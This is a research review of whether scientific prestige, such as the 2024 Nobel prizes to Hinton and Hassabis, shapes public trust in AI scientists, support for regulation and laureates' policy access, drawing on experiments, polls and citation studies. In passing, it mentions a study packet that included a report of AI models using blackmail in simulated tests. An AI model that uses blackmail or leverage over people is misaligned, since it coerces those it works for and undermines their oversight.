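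Participants in July also supported the specific rules that Engagious proposed, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a famous messenger may fail to make people fear extinction without reducing their support for regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, similarly suggests that warnings about extinction are unlikely to build a civic movement, even though authority figures had attracted heavy news coverage since ChatGPT launched.

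Research on COVID-19 shows a similar pattern in larger samples. Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) reported ten experiments with 85,191 participants. Facts and guidance made people of every party more willing to get vaccinated or wear a mask, while endorsements from political leaders and celebrities often made them less willing. In *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from having a panel of medical professionals endorse corrections of common mistakes about vaccines. A similar approach had worked in Italy, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

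### What taking sides costs

A laureate who campaigns for a law gives audiences a new reason to doubt the laureate's independence. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) measured this doubt by asking 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics. The academics varied in seniority, university, field, gender and the political slant of their Twitter posts, which the researchers based on real posts.

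| Slant of the posts | Loss of credibility compared with a neutral scientist |
|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Respondents found senior scientists and those at top universities more credible, but a scientist's politics affected the ratings more than any other attribute. Much of the penalty for partisan scientists came from respondents in the opposing party. Democrats rated Democratic and neutral scientists about equally and Republican ones lower.

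The posts concerned abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution and racial equality, and an American's views on these topics are a strong clue to their party. Support for licensing AI models is a weaker clue, and Engagious found support for AI rules among both conservatives and liberals. Alabrese and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost almost no credibility by advocating a policy, unless the policy was nuclear power. Together, the two results suggest that a laureate can ask for a law without losing much credibility until supporting the law becomes a sign of party membership, but nobody has tested this with AI.

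Scientific institutions can lose trust in the same way. *Nature*, one of the most prestigious scientific journals, endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* describes a large preregistered experiment (one whose plan was published in advance) that Floyd Zhang ran the following year on how Americans responded. Reading about the endorsement did not change opinions of the candidates, according to *Nature*'s own summary, *Political endorsements can affect scientific credibility* (2023). It did reduce some people's confidence in the journal and in American scientists generally. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* reports that the loss was large among supporters of Donald Trump, who also became less interested in the journal's information about COVID-19, while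 Biden's supporters gained little or no trust.

In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief that humans cause it, the scientists' skill, and the scientists' bias, meaning a tendency to take a position regardless of the evidence. Among participants given no further information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale.

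Participants also changed their opinions of the scientists, mainly of their skill, and this accounted for 45% of the effect in this group. In two further samples the share was 40% and 9%, so its size is uncertain. Agreement among the scientists also made them look more biased. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, belief fell for 54% of participants, some of whom may have found such strong agreement suspicious.

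Orchinik and colleagues then tried to improve the scientists' image directly. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised perceived skill, and it raised belief by about 2.4 points. Another paragraph, on the institutional checks that limit bias in the field, had no clear effect on belief. Neither paragraph changed perceived bias much. A prize resembles the first paragraph because it is a sign of scientific skill. If suspicion of bias is as hard to reduce in AI, a laureate who works for a developer would be seen as more skilled but would still face most of that suspicion.

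### Before and after a warning

Several researchers have measured opinions about AI risk before and after people heard a warning. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) have come closest to testing Hinton's influence, though their study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, was designed to test whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. They found little or no immediate effect in a sample of 815 Americans. To check whether any text could change opinions in one sitting, they gave 97 of these people three alarming articles, including a news story about Hinton's departure from Google and his warnings.

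After reading the packet, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the danger Hinton stresses most. Everyone who read the material saw Hinton's name alongside an overview of catastrophic risks and a report of AI models using blackmail in simulated tests, so the results cannot separate his influence from that of the other content.

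An earlier study shows how easy it is to credit a result to a celebrity. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, showed ten articles and videos about AI risk to 500 American and Dutch participants, with 50 people for each item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, though there was no control group. A CNN clip headlined with a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking did especially well, and one reader of the summary suggested that this was because of Hawking's reputation for genius. Another pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mostly about Hawking had produced unremarkable results.

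A speaker without a major scientific prize can also shift an audience's views. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 of roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody restrained AI companies rose from about 50% to about 70%. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

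People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual, and these attendees started out far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Those who filled in both surveys may have been more engaged than those who left, and some may have felt they should agree with the speaker. Soares also co-wrote the study. The rise is believable for that audience on that evening, but it should not be generalized further.

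### Why reviewers may be easier to impress

The finance reviewers appear to have responded to prestige more strongly than the public did, though recommendations to reject a paper and points on an opinion scale are different measures and can't be compared directly. Part of the gap probably comes from the experiments' designs, since Huber and colleagues compared a laureate with an unknown, while Brodeur and colleagues compared an unremarkable scientist with a journalist reporting on science. Readers also have to recognize a name for it to influence them, and finance researchers know who Vernon Smith is.

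The task also matters. Reviewers must decide whether a paper is good enough, and competent reviewers often disagree. A Nobel Prize is relevant evidence on that question, so it can sway a reviewer who is unsure. A citizen asked about regulating AI also has to consider jobs, freedom, foreign competition and whether the speaker stands to profit, and a prize is not evidence about any of these. Many citizens can rely on their political party's position instead. Reviewers also belong to the profession that gave Smith his standing, and may feel that they are more likely to be mistaken than he is.

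If this explanation is right, officials with technical training would be the most influenced by scientific prestige, as Kwak's account of cultural capture also implies. A legislator without that training may respond more like the public, and pay more attention to voters than to laureates. Prestige could then affect a technical standard without changing public opinion. None of these experimenters recruited regulators or legislators, so applying their results to officials remains a guess.

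### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published randomised experiment appears to have varied whether a message about AI came from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis or "a Nobel laureate". Two studies varied the content and style of their messages, but not the speaker's prestige. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 participants on what people worry about after reading about catastrophe. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a test in which 1,200 Americans read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture or nothing about AI risk. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, and the hopeful one raised support for regulation the most.

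A suitable message already exists. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. As Kestin and Soares note, its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the head of Google DeepMind, who was Hassabis. An experimenter could truthfully attribute the same sentence to any of them, and could truthfully mention or omit a prize. Five groups would be enough for a first test:

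| Group | Description of the person who signed the statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Hinton, as a retired professor of computer science |
| 3 | Hinton, as a retired professor of computer science and Nobel laureate |
| 4 | Hassabis, as the head of an AI company |
| 5 | Hassabis, as the head of an AI company and Nobel laureate |

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show what the prize adds for a scientist who has left the industry, and comparing groups 4 and 5 would show the same for an executive. Some participants would already know about the prizes, so the researchers would have to ask about this at the end and analyse those people separately. Hinton and Hassabis differ in many ways besides their jobs, so comparing the two men would be less reliable than comparing two descriptions of the same man.

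The groups would have to be large. The figures that Brodeur and colleagues published imply that answers about regulation had a standard deviation of about 48 points on their 200-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 48² ÷ 5² ≈ 1,450 people,

or some 7,250 in all. That is more than three times the size of their experiment, though smaller than several that researchers have already run on other messages.

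Participants should rate the speaker's competence and independence separately, because a prize ought to change only the competence rating. They should also choose between specific rules, such as a company's own safety plan and a public licence. A general question about "more regulation" would not identify people who want a new law but would let developers write it.

The 2023 statement is a warning, so this test would show only whether prestige helps a call for caution. People are more likely to defer to a reassurance. To test this, researchers could invent a scientist who says that a new model is safe and needs no outside testing, vary the scientist's employer and prizes, and tell participants afterwards that the person was fictional. They could also show the same materials to legislative staff and agency engineers, although few would probably take part. A second survey four weeks later would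 show whether any effect had faded, as it did among Hovland and Weiss's students.

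## What surveys show about trust in AI scientists and company leaders

Pollsters have asked the public about AI scientists as a group and about AI company leaders. The answers show how much people already trust each group, and whether they doubt its ability or its motives. No experiment has yet measured how much Hinton's prize adds to his credibility.

### AI scientists compared with other scientists

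*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed American comparison of public views of AI scientists and other scientists. The researchers surveyed a panel representing US adults about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each round had 1,538 to 1,716 participants, but in February 2024 only half of them, 779 people, answered the detailed questions about AI.

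The 13 questions cover five factors: credibility (for example, whether the scientists are competent), prudence (whether their work has unintended consequences), lack of bias, readiness to correct mistakes, and benefit to the country and to people like the respondent. On average, AI scientists scored significantly lower than the other two groups in both years, while climate scientists and scientists in general scored about the same. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) gives the percentages who agreed with each statement in the early rounds:

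| Statement | AI scientists, February 2024 | Scientists in general, February 2024 | Climate scientists, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are competent | 49% | 68% | 62% |
| They are trustworthy | 28% | 55% | 54% |
| They share my values | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| They give the public unbiased conclusions | 23% | 43% | 47% |
| Their work has unintended consequences | 59% | 35% | 40% |

Americans rate AI scientists below other scientists, by a wider margin on trustworthiness than on competence. While 11% disagreed that AI scientists were competent, people split almost evenly on whether they were trustworthy, 28% to 27%, and 45% neither agreed nor disagreed. Many Americans therefore had no settled opinion on trustworthiness for a famous scientist to overturn, but a Nobel Prize is mainly evidence of competence, on which AI scientists already rated better.

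The belief that AI research has unintended consequences explains only part of AI scientists' low overall score, though Walter and colleagues attribute the score to it. AI scientists did score worst on that question, but in 2025 they trailed scientists in general by 0.52 points on it and by 0.59 points on trustworthiness, on scales from 1 to 5. The gaps on shared values and personal benefit were also above half a point.

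That question is also ambiguous. Respondents judged whether AI scientists' work "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Hinton would presumably say yes, and so would people who believe the warnings of the most eminent AI scientists. Their answers would lower the whole profession's score.

Political views made little difference to how people rated AI scientists. In 2025 liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Ideology explained 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists that year, compared with 31% for climate scientists. AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet", Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. This helps a laureate who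 wants to campaign for an AI law, because Alabrese and colleagues found that partisan scientists lose credibility mainly with the other party.

### Before and after the 2024 Nobels

The two survey rounds on AI took place eight months before and four months after the Nobel Prizes to Hinton, Hassabis and Jumper. Overall ratings of AI scientists did not change significantly between them. Ratings of scientists in general are a useful comparison, because anything that affected trust in all scientists should have changed both sets of ratings.

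| Rating from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | AI scientists, 2024 and 2025 | Scientists in general, 2024 and 2025 | Gain of AI scientists relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.55, 3.65 | 3.91, 3.91 | +0.10 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.99, 2.97 | 3.60, 3.56 | +0.02 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.26, 2.33 | 2.93, 2.85 | +0.15 |
| Benefit to people like me | 3.15, 3.34 | 3.81, 3.88 | +0.12 |

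Perceived competence rose slightly and perceived trustworthiness did not, as expected if the prizes had an effect. But the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.15 points either way for each number in the last column, and with 13 questions, one could easily change that much by chance. Perceived competence could also have risen because people had started using chatbots and found them helpful.

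The results don't separate people who had heard of the prizes from those who had not. If a tenth of the public had heard of them, and the news raised the competence rating they gave by half a point, the average would rise by 0.05 points, too little for a survey of this size to detect. So the survey is good evidence against a large, lasting change across the whole public, but only weak evidence against a change among people who follow science news.

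### Ability and motives in 68 countries

Outside the United States, too, people rate scientists' ability above their motives. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for good intentions and 3.33 for openness to other people's views. Of those surveyed, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, and 57% thought most scientists were honest. In most countries, a majority wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking.

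The survey asked about scientists in general, so its results may not apply to every kind. Members of the public may think of a doctor or an astronomer when they hear "scientist". *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises earlier research for mostly treating all scientific occupations as alike. The 68-country survey had a separate question about climate scientists. Researchers who analysed it wrote on changemakr.asia that people in 43 countries trusted climate scientists significantly less than scientists in general, while people in six others, including China and Germany, trusted them more. The average gap was only about 0.1 points, and part of it may be due to the survey using one question for climate scientists and 12 for scientists in general.

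### Scientists, executives and officials

Changing the label from scientist to company leader makes a much larger difference. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks how much confidence people have in various groups to act in the public's best interests. *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026), published in January 2026, reports that 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that in November, only 33% had that much confidence in technology company leaders.

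In November, Pew asked 1,754 adults how much confidence they had in technology company leaders, and only 4% had a great deal. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) gives scores of 32% for elected officials, 38% for business leaders and 52% for journalists. Ludwig describes technology leaders as the lowest-rated group, but the difference between them and elected officials is well within the margin of error, so legislators who defer to AI executives are deferring to people the public trusts about as little as it trusts legislators.

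Scientists who work on AI fall between scientists and executives. In February 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked all 1,555 participants how far they trusted several groups to act in the best interest of "people like you":

| Group | A lot or a great deal | A moderate amount | A little or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 39% | 26% | 34% |
| Scientists | 36% | 36% | 28% |
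| Journalists | 16% | 36% | 48% |
| Scientists working on AI | 12% | 34% | 54% |
| Business leaders | 5% | 32% | 63% |

On this measure, AI scientists score closer to business leaders than to other scientists. Respondents may have pictured someone who works for a company. The question did not distinguish company employees from university professors like Bengio, so it cannot show how much independence from companies would increase trust.

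People trust executives even less when pollsters name them. In August 2026 a CNBC poll asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman, 70% Elon Musk and 71% Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. None of these four has a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, so their ratings don't show whether a prize would make people trust an executive like Hassabis more.

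*How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reports that 54% of American adults had an unfavourable view of Musk in early 2025. CNBC's later, higher figure does not establish that his reputation fell, because its survey covered only young people and asked specifically about AI.

### What trust predicts about policy

Trust in AI companies could weaken regulation if people who trust them see less need for it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tested this using 1,099 Americans' answers to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The answers date from May to July 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

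Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI development and for bans on AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient machines. They then estimated how support changed with each kind of trust, holding the other kinds and people's backgrounds constant. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of the factor on the left. The "equal worry" columns compare people who saw AI as equally risky.

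| Factor | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, equal worry | Bans | Bans, equal worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

People who trusted companies about 1.8 points more on a seven-point scale supported slowing AI about 0.4 points less. Among people equally worried about AI, the difference was roughly half as large. Trust in companies may make AI seem safer, but it is just as possible that people who already think AI is dangerous distrust those who build it. A survey taken at one time can't show which comes first.

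The result for trust in government is less certain. Two of the three questions used to measure it asked whether governments had the power to regulate AI, and someone can believe that without trusting them. With only the direct question about trust, the effect on support for slowing AI drops from 0.23 to 0.09. Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less inclined to support slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. This is because people who trust governments on AI also tend to trust companies. The positive effect appears only in comparisons between people who trust companies equally.

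The measure of trust in companies has another weakness for studying prestige. It averages a general question about trust with one on whether AI's creators put safety before profit and one on whether they can control what they build. Because this mixes views of motives with views of ability, the results don't show whether a company would face less demand for regulation if a scientific triumph only made it seem more able.

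Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no such link in a larger and newer survey. In December 2025 they questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government was significantly associated with agreeing that AI "requires regulation". People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it does, as in the AIMS survey.

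The two findings are compatible. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation in general, and a person who admires Google may want AI regulated and expect Google to help write the rules. Slowing AI development would hurt Google, so admiration for the company should have more effect on whether people support a slowdown. The findings also come from different countries and dates.

Lundgren and Tallberg addressed deference more closely in an experiment within the survey. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety over innovation by a margin of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government to company control, but by only about a quarter of that margin.

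Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government control. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by companies. Respondents with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs favoured government control more strongly than others, though they cared less about putting safety before innovation. Officials tend to come from this group, but the survey did not sample them separately. The published comparisons also do not divide people by how much they trust technology firms, so they cannot show whether that trust leads people to favour self-regulation.

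Trust in AI scientists is also modestly linked to support for public funding. In 2025, Walter and colleagues found that belief in the benefits of AI research predicted support for federal funding about twice as strongly as the scientists' perceived credibility did. Political ideology predicted support for funding science in general but not for funding AI.

### Public concern in 2026

In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% were content with the pace and 8% wanted it to go faster (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, while only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation.

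People who want government to act on AI do not think highly of the politicians who would do it. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and Americans had little confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Low trust in politicians might make independent scientists more attractive as advisers, but AP-NORC's published findings do not address this.

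In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys, all of which found more negative views than positive ones.

Americans are more evenly split on whether they like AI. In early October, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). If that poll and AP-NORC's are both accurate, at least one American in ten likes AI but thinks it is developing too fast.

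### Has scientific success reduced concern?

The available polls give little sign that public concern about AI fell steadily between the 2024 Nobels and the mathematical proofs of 2026, as it should have if great results reassured people, though few polls repeated the same question over exactly that period. Ratings of AI scientists were flat from 2024 to 2025. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scepticism about AI in Pew's polling crossed a symbolic threshold for the first time in August 2026. Navigator Research recorded a move in the other direction, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to an almost even split in October, though a single month's change is weak evidence of a trend.

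*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults became more pessimistic between 2022 and 2026 about what AI would do for patients. This happened even though medicine should be a favourable case, since AlphaFold2 won its makers a Nobel for work on proteins. In the paper's June survey of 3,488 Americans of all ages, 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Respondents were judging AI in medical care and may still have welcomed its use in laboratory research.

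Even a perfect series of polls would not show how the scientific results affected public opinion, because different effects could produce the same poll numbers. Suppose concern rose from 60% to 64% in a year. The results might have had no effect, while a security incident added four points. They might have reduced concern by five points while incidents and fears about jobs added nine. Or they might have caused the whole rise, because a machine that can prove what no mathematician could may look harder to control.

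Many other things influenced public concern about AI in 2026. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and that data centres had become an issue in major election races. Some of the warnings came from prestigious scientists such as Hinton. If the public believed him, his prestige would increase concern, so growing concern is not evidence that people have stopped trusting AI scientists.

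A survey already under way when a prize is announced would allow a better test. For the prize announced on 8 October 2024, pollsters could have compared people interviewed just before the announcement with similar people interviewed just after it, when little else would have had time to change.

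## What happens to attention, access and influence after a major prize

Google and Wikipedia record what people look up, so researchers can measure public interest in a scientist before and after a prize even if no one ran a poll. Citations similarly show how other scientists respond. Evidence on access to officials comes mostly from laureates' own accounts, and there is hardly any systematic evidence on whether that access changes decisions.

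### Public attention

Most people who look up a new laureate do so within days. Baram-Tsabari and Segev (2015), in *The half-life of a “teachable moment”*, tracked Google searches and news coverage for the Nobel Prizes of 2004 to 2011. Searches fell by half between the day of the announcement and the next day, and the burst of interest lasted no more than a week on average. News coverage faded more slowly. *Global and local “teachable moments”* (2018), by the same researchers, found a similar peak for science laureates from 2012 to 2016. Searches for the discoveries continued for much longer, but they rose and fell with the academic year, so many probably came from students. Interest also depended partly on nationality. In Turkey, for example, Turkish-born Aziz Sancar attracted far more searches than the two scientists who shared the 2015 chemistry prize with him.

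*Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory* (Macedo, Oyarzun and colleagues, 2026) found a more lasting effect on Wikipedia. Views of laureates' biographies rose by 1,369% in the year of the prize. Five years later they had fallen by about two-thirds from that peak but were still about 400% above their earlier level. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 economics prize, described a similar experience in The Harvard Gazette's *You won a Nobel Prize. Now what?* At first everyone wanted his opinion on everything. They soon discovered that he didn't have all the answers, but he still received much more attention than before the prize.

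The increase is so large partly because most science laureates are unknown to the public before they win. An Oscar raised page views by only 67% in the year of the award and 110% in the year after, and Macedo and colleagues think this is probably because Oscar winners are already famous. Geoffrey Hinton was well known before his Nobel, so his audience probably grew proportionally less than the average laureate's. The Wikipedia figures also include literature and peace laureates, and they leave out anyone whose page went a month without a view, which would exclude scientists who had no page until they won.

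People who look up a laureate don't necessarily believe what the laureate says. According to *Give science and peace a chance*, a study of laureates' speeches, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman thought that the prize affected science mainly by improving its public image. If so, the prize might benefit scientists in general more than the winner. But the Annenberg surveys found no clear improvement in the reputation of AI scientists after the 2024 prizes.

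### The winners' research

*Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) traced the careers of 545 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. The average impact of their papers, measured by citations, was 11.1% lower in the year after the prize than in the year before, and recovered by the fourth year. The Matthew effect implies the opposite, that a laureate's new papers should attract more citations than before. The drop was largest in physics, at 18.1%, and smallest in chemistry, at 4.8%. Laureates published about as many papers as before, and their funding stayed roughly constant.

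Many laureates also changed subject. After the prize, 14.2% of their papers were on a new topic, compared with 1.8% when the researchers shuffled the topics at random. The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn worked almost entirely on one family of molecules until he won in 1987, then spent most of the next decade on a topic he had never published on before.

Li and colleagues go further than the figures support when they take the dip as a sign that scientists respond to the quality of work and not to its author's status. The new topics tended to be less popular, and papers on them might have found even fewer readers without a laureate's name. The peer reviewers who were kinder to Vernon Smith's paper when they saw his name certainly responded to status.

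Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) avoided this problem in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* by studying papers that scientists had written before they received an honour, since the honour could not have changed the papers' content. The honour was an appointment by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit that funds leading mid-career American life scientists. Citations to the earlier papers rose, but only a little and for a short time. The increase was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less eminent.

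These two conditions have opposite implications for AI. Most legislators can't judge a claim about AI themselves, so a prize should influence them more than it influences other scientists. But Hinton and Demis Hassabis were already eminent before October 2024, so another honour should add less to their standing than to a little-known researcher's.

Laureates may also have less time for research. *Resting on Their Laureates?* (Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) compared 140 winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine with 176 winners of the Lasker Award, a prestigious but less famous prize for medical research. It matched each laureate with Lasker winners in the same field who were born within ten years of the laureate. In the decade before the Nobel, future laureates published about one more paper a year than the Lasker winners. Ten years after it, they published about one fewer a year.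 Their new papers drew on older ideas and no longer attracted more citations than the Lasker winners' papers.

Li and colleagues found no fall in the number of papers laureates published, but they looked at all three sciences, covered only four years after the prize, and compared laureates with their own earlier output. They could easily have missed a gap that opens slowly or only in medicine.

Bhattacharya and colleagues think laureates most likely publish less after the prize because they spend more time leading institutions, serving on government bodies and speaking to the public. If they are right, the drop in papers is an indirect sign of greater access to officials. But the researchers didn't count committee seats or hours, and they offer two other explanations. Laureates may feel they have less left to prove, or they may have had an exceptional run that would have ended anyway. The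 comparison group is also unusual, because more than half the winners of the Lasker's basic research award later win a Nobel, and hoping for one may keep them working hard.

### Neighbouring scientists and topics

A major award may draw attention away from other scientists who work on the same subject as the winner. *Status Spillovers*, by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, examined 393 Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointments. It paired older papers by other scientists that closely resembled a winner's work with unrelated papers from the same journal issue. Citations to the two groups followed almost the same trend until the appointment. Afterwards the similar papers received about 7% fewer citations a year than the trend implied, and they never recovered. Some papers lost fewer citations, or gained them, depending on the scientists' connections and on how new and prestigious the field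 was.

Scientific topics tend to grow after a researcher associated with them wins a prize. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined 405 prizes, including the Turing Award, and 11,539 topics linked to their winners. It matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years. Ten years after the prize, the topics linked to prizewinners were producing 40% more papers than the matched topics and had attracted 37% more newcomers. A smaller sample of topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health showed no sign that extra money explained the growth.

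A topic can grow while its older papers receive less attention, because newcomers write their own papers and may cite only the winner's work for background. The studies also cover different prizes. Jin and colleagues don't claim that prizes cause the growth. A committee may recognise that a topic is about to grow before the publication figures show it, and matching on past growth can't rule that out.

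Growth was greatest when the prize honoured recent work. AlphaFold2 fits that description much better than Hinton's research from the 1980s. More researchers in a field could help a regulator find someone independent of a developer to check its claims, unless the newcomers all join the same few companies.

If political attention works the same way, Hinton's Nobel could interest more officials in AI risk while leaving less credit for people who made the same argument earlier. Nobody has tested this.

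### Access to officials

Laureates often say the prize gives them access they did not have before. The sociologist Massimiano Bucchi collects several such stories in *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, an extract from his book on the Nobel Prize. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize in 1993, said he could get into any office in the world, at least once. Hiroshi Amano, a physics laureate in 2014, said his invitations to speak had increased by 1,000%. Francis Crick received so many requests that he printed a form for refusing them, with boxes to tick for giving a lecture, appearing on television or curing the sender's disease.

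These are anecdotes, and laureates are more likely to remember the opportunities they gained, while writers choose the most striking stories. One of Bucchi's examples is better evidence than the rest because little changed besides the prize. In 1996 a committee of British experts rejected a funding request from the chemist Harold Kroto. Two hours later the Academy announced that he had won a Nobel, and the committee reversed its decision. It had learned nothing new about the project, but it now knew that another group of experts thought very highly of the applicant.

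Access can also mean a formal seat in the legislature. Three Italian science laureates, Guglielmo Marconi, Rita Levi-Montalcini and Carlo Rubbia, became senators for life. Most laureates get only a conversation, which may achieve nothing. When President Richard Nixon sent Salvador Luria a telegram congratulating him on his 1969 medicine prize, Luria sent one back asking Nixon to end the American intervention in Vietnam, but American troops stayed until 1973.

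Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 economics prize, told The Harvard Gazette that his fame had brought him many chances to testify before legislatures, serve on task forces and help draft legislation on election reform. He did not say whether any of it passed. He also said that journalists ask him about unemployment forecasts and the war in Ukraine, subjects on which he has no special knowledge, and that it is tempting to answer. William Kaelin, a medicine laureate, finds that people listen to him in a new way, but he is careful about which petitions he signs because the prize did not make him an expert on Middle East peace. Both men recognise the risk of trespassing that Ballantyne discusses, and they describe audiences that encourage it.

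In the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm* (2024), published two months after his Nobel Prize was announced, Hinton said the prize would make people take him more seriously when he talked about AI risks. Strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence to the other passengers. He had also been invited to join Nobel Peace Prize laureates in an online discussion about AI and nuclear weapons. His remark is a prediction, though, and the profile, an affectionate one by his own university, gives no example of an official who had ignored him before the prize and listened afterwards.

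Government reports leave a more systematic record, because researchers can count the scientific papers they cite. Two studies of these citations differ on what best predicts them. *Societal and scientific impact of policy research* (2024) found that mentions in news and blogs were the best predictor that a policy document would cite a paper, and that academic citations were among the worst. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (2025) found that academic citations were the best predictor by far, with news and blogs well behind, and that a measure of the journal's prestige had a tiny negative effect.

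Both sets of results show that papers in the news get more policy citations. A Nobel brings news coverage, so this is one plausible way for a prize to lead to citations in government reports. But journalists may choose research that is already relevant to policy, and neither set of results shows whether having a prize-winning author affects policy citations.

### What laureates' open letters achieved

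An open letter states publicly what its signatories want, so readers can compare the request with what happened afterwards. Laureates have signed many such letters on subjects other than AI.

| Date | Signatories | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2003 | Laureates including the physicists Hans Bethe and Charles Townes | No preventive war on Iraq without broad international support | The United States led an invasion in March 2003 |
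| October 2012 | 68 science laureates | Re-elect Barack Obama | He won |
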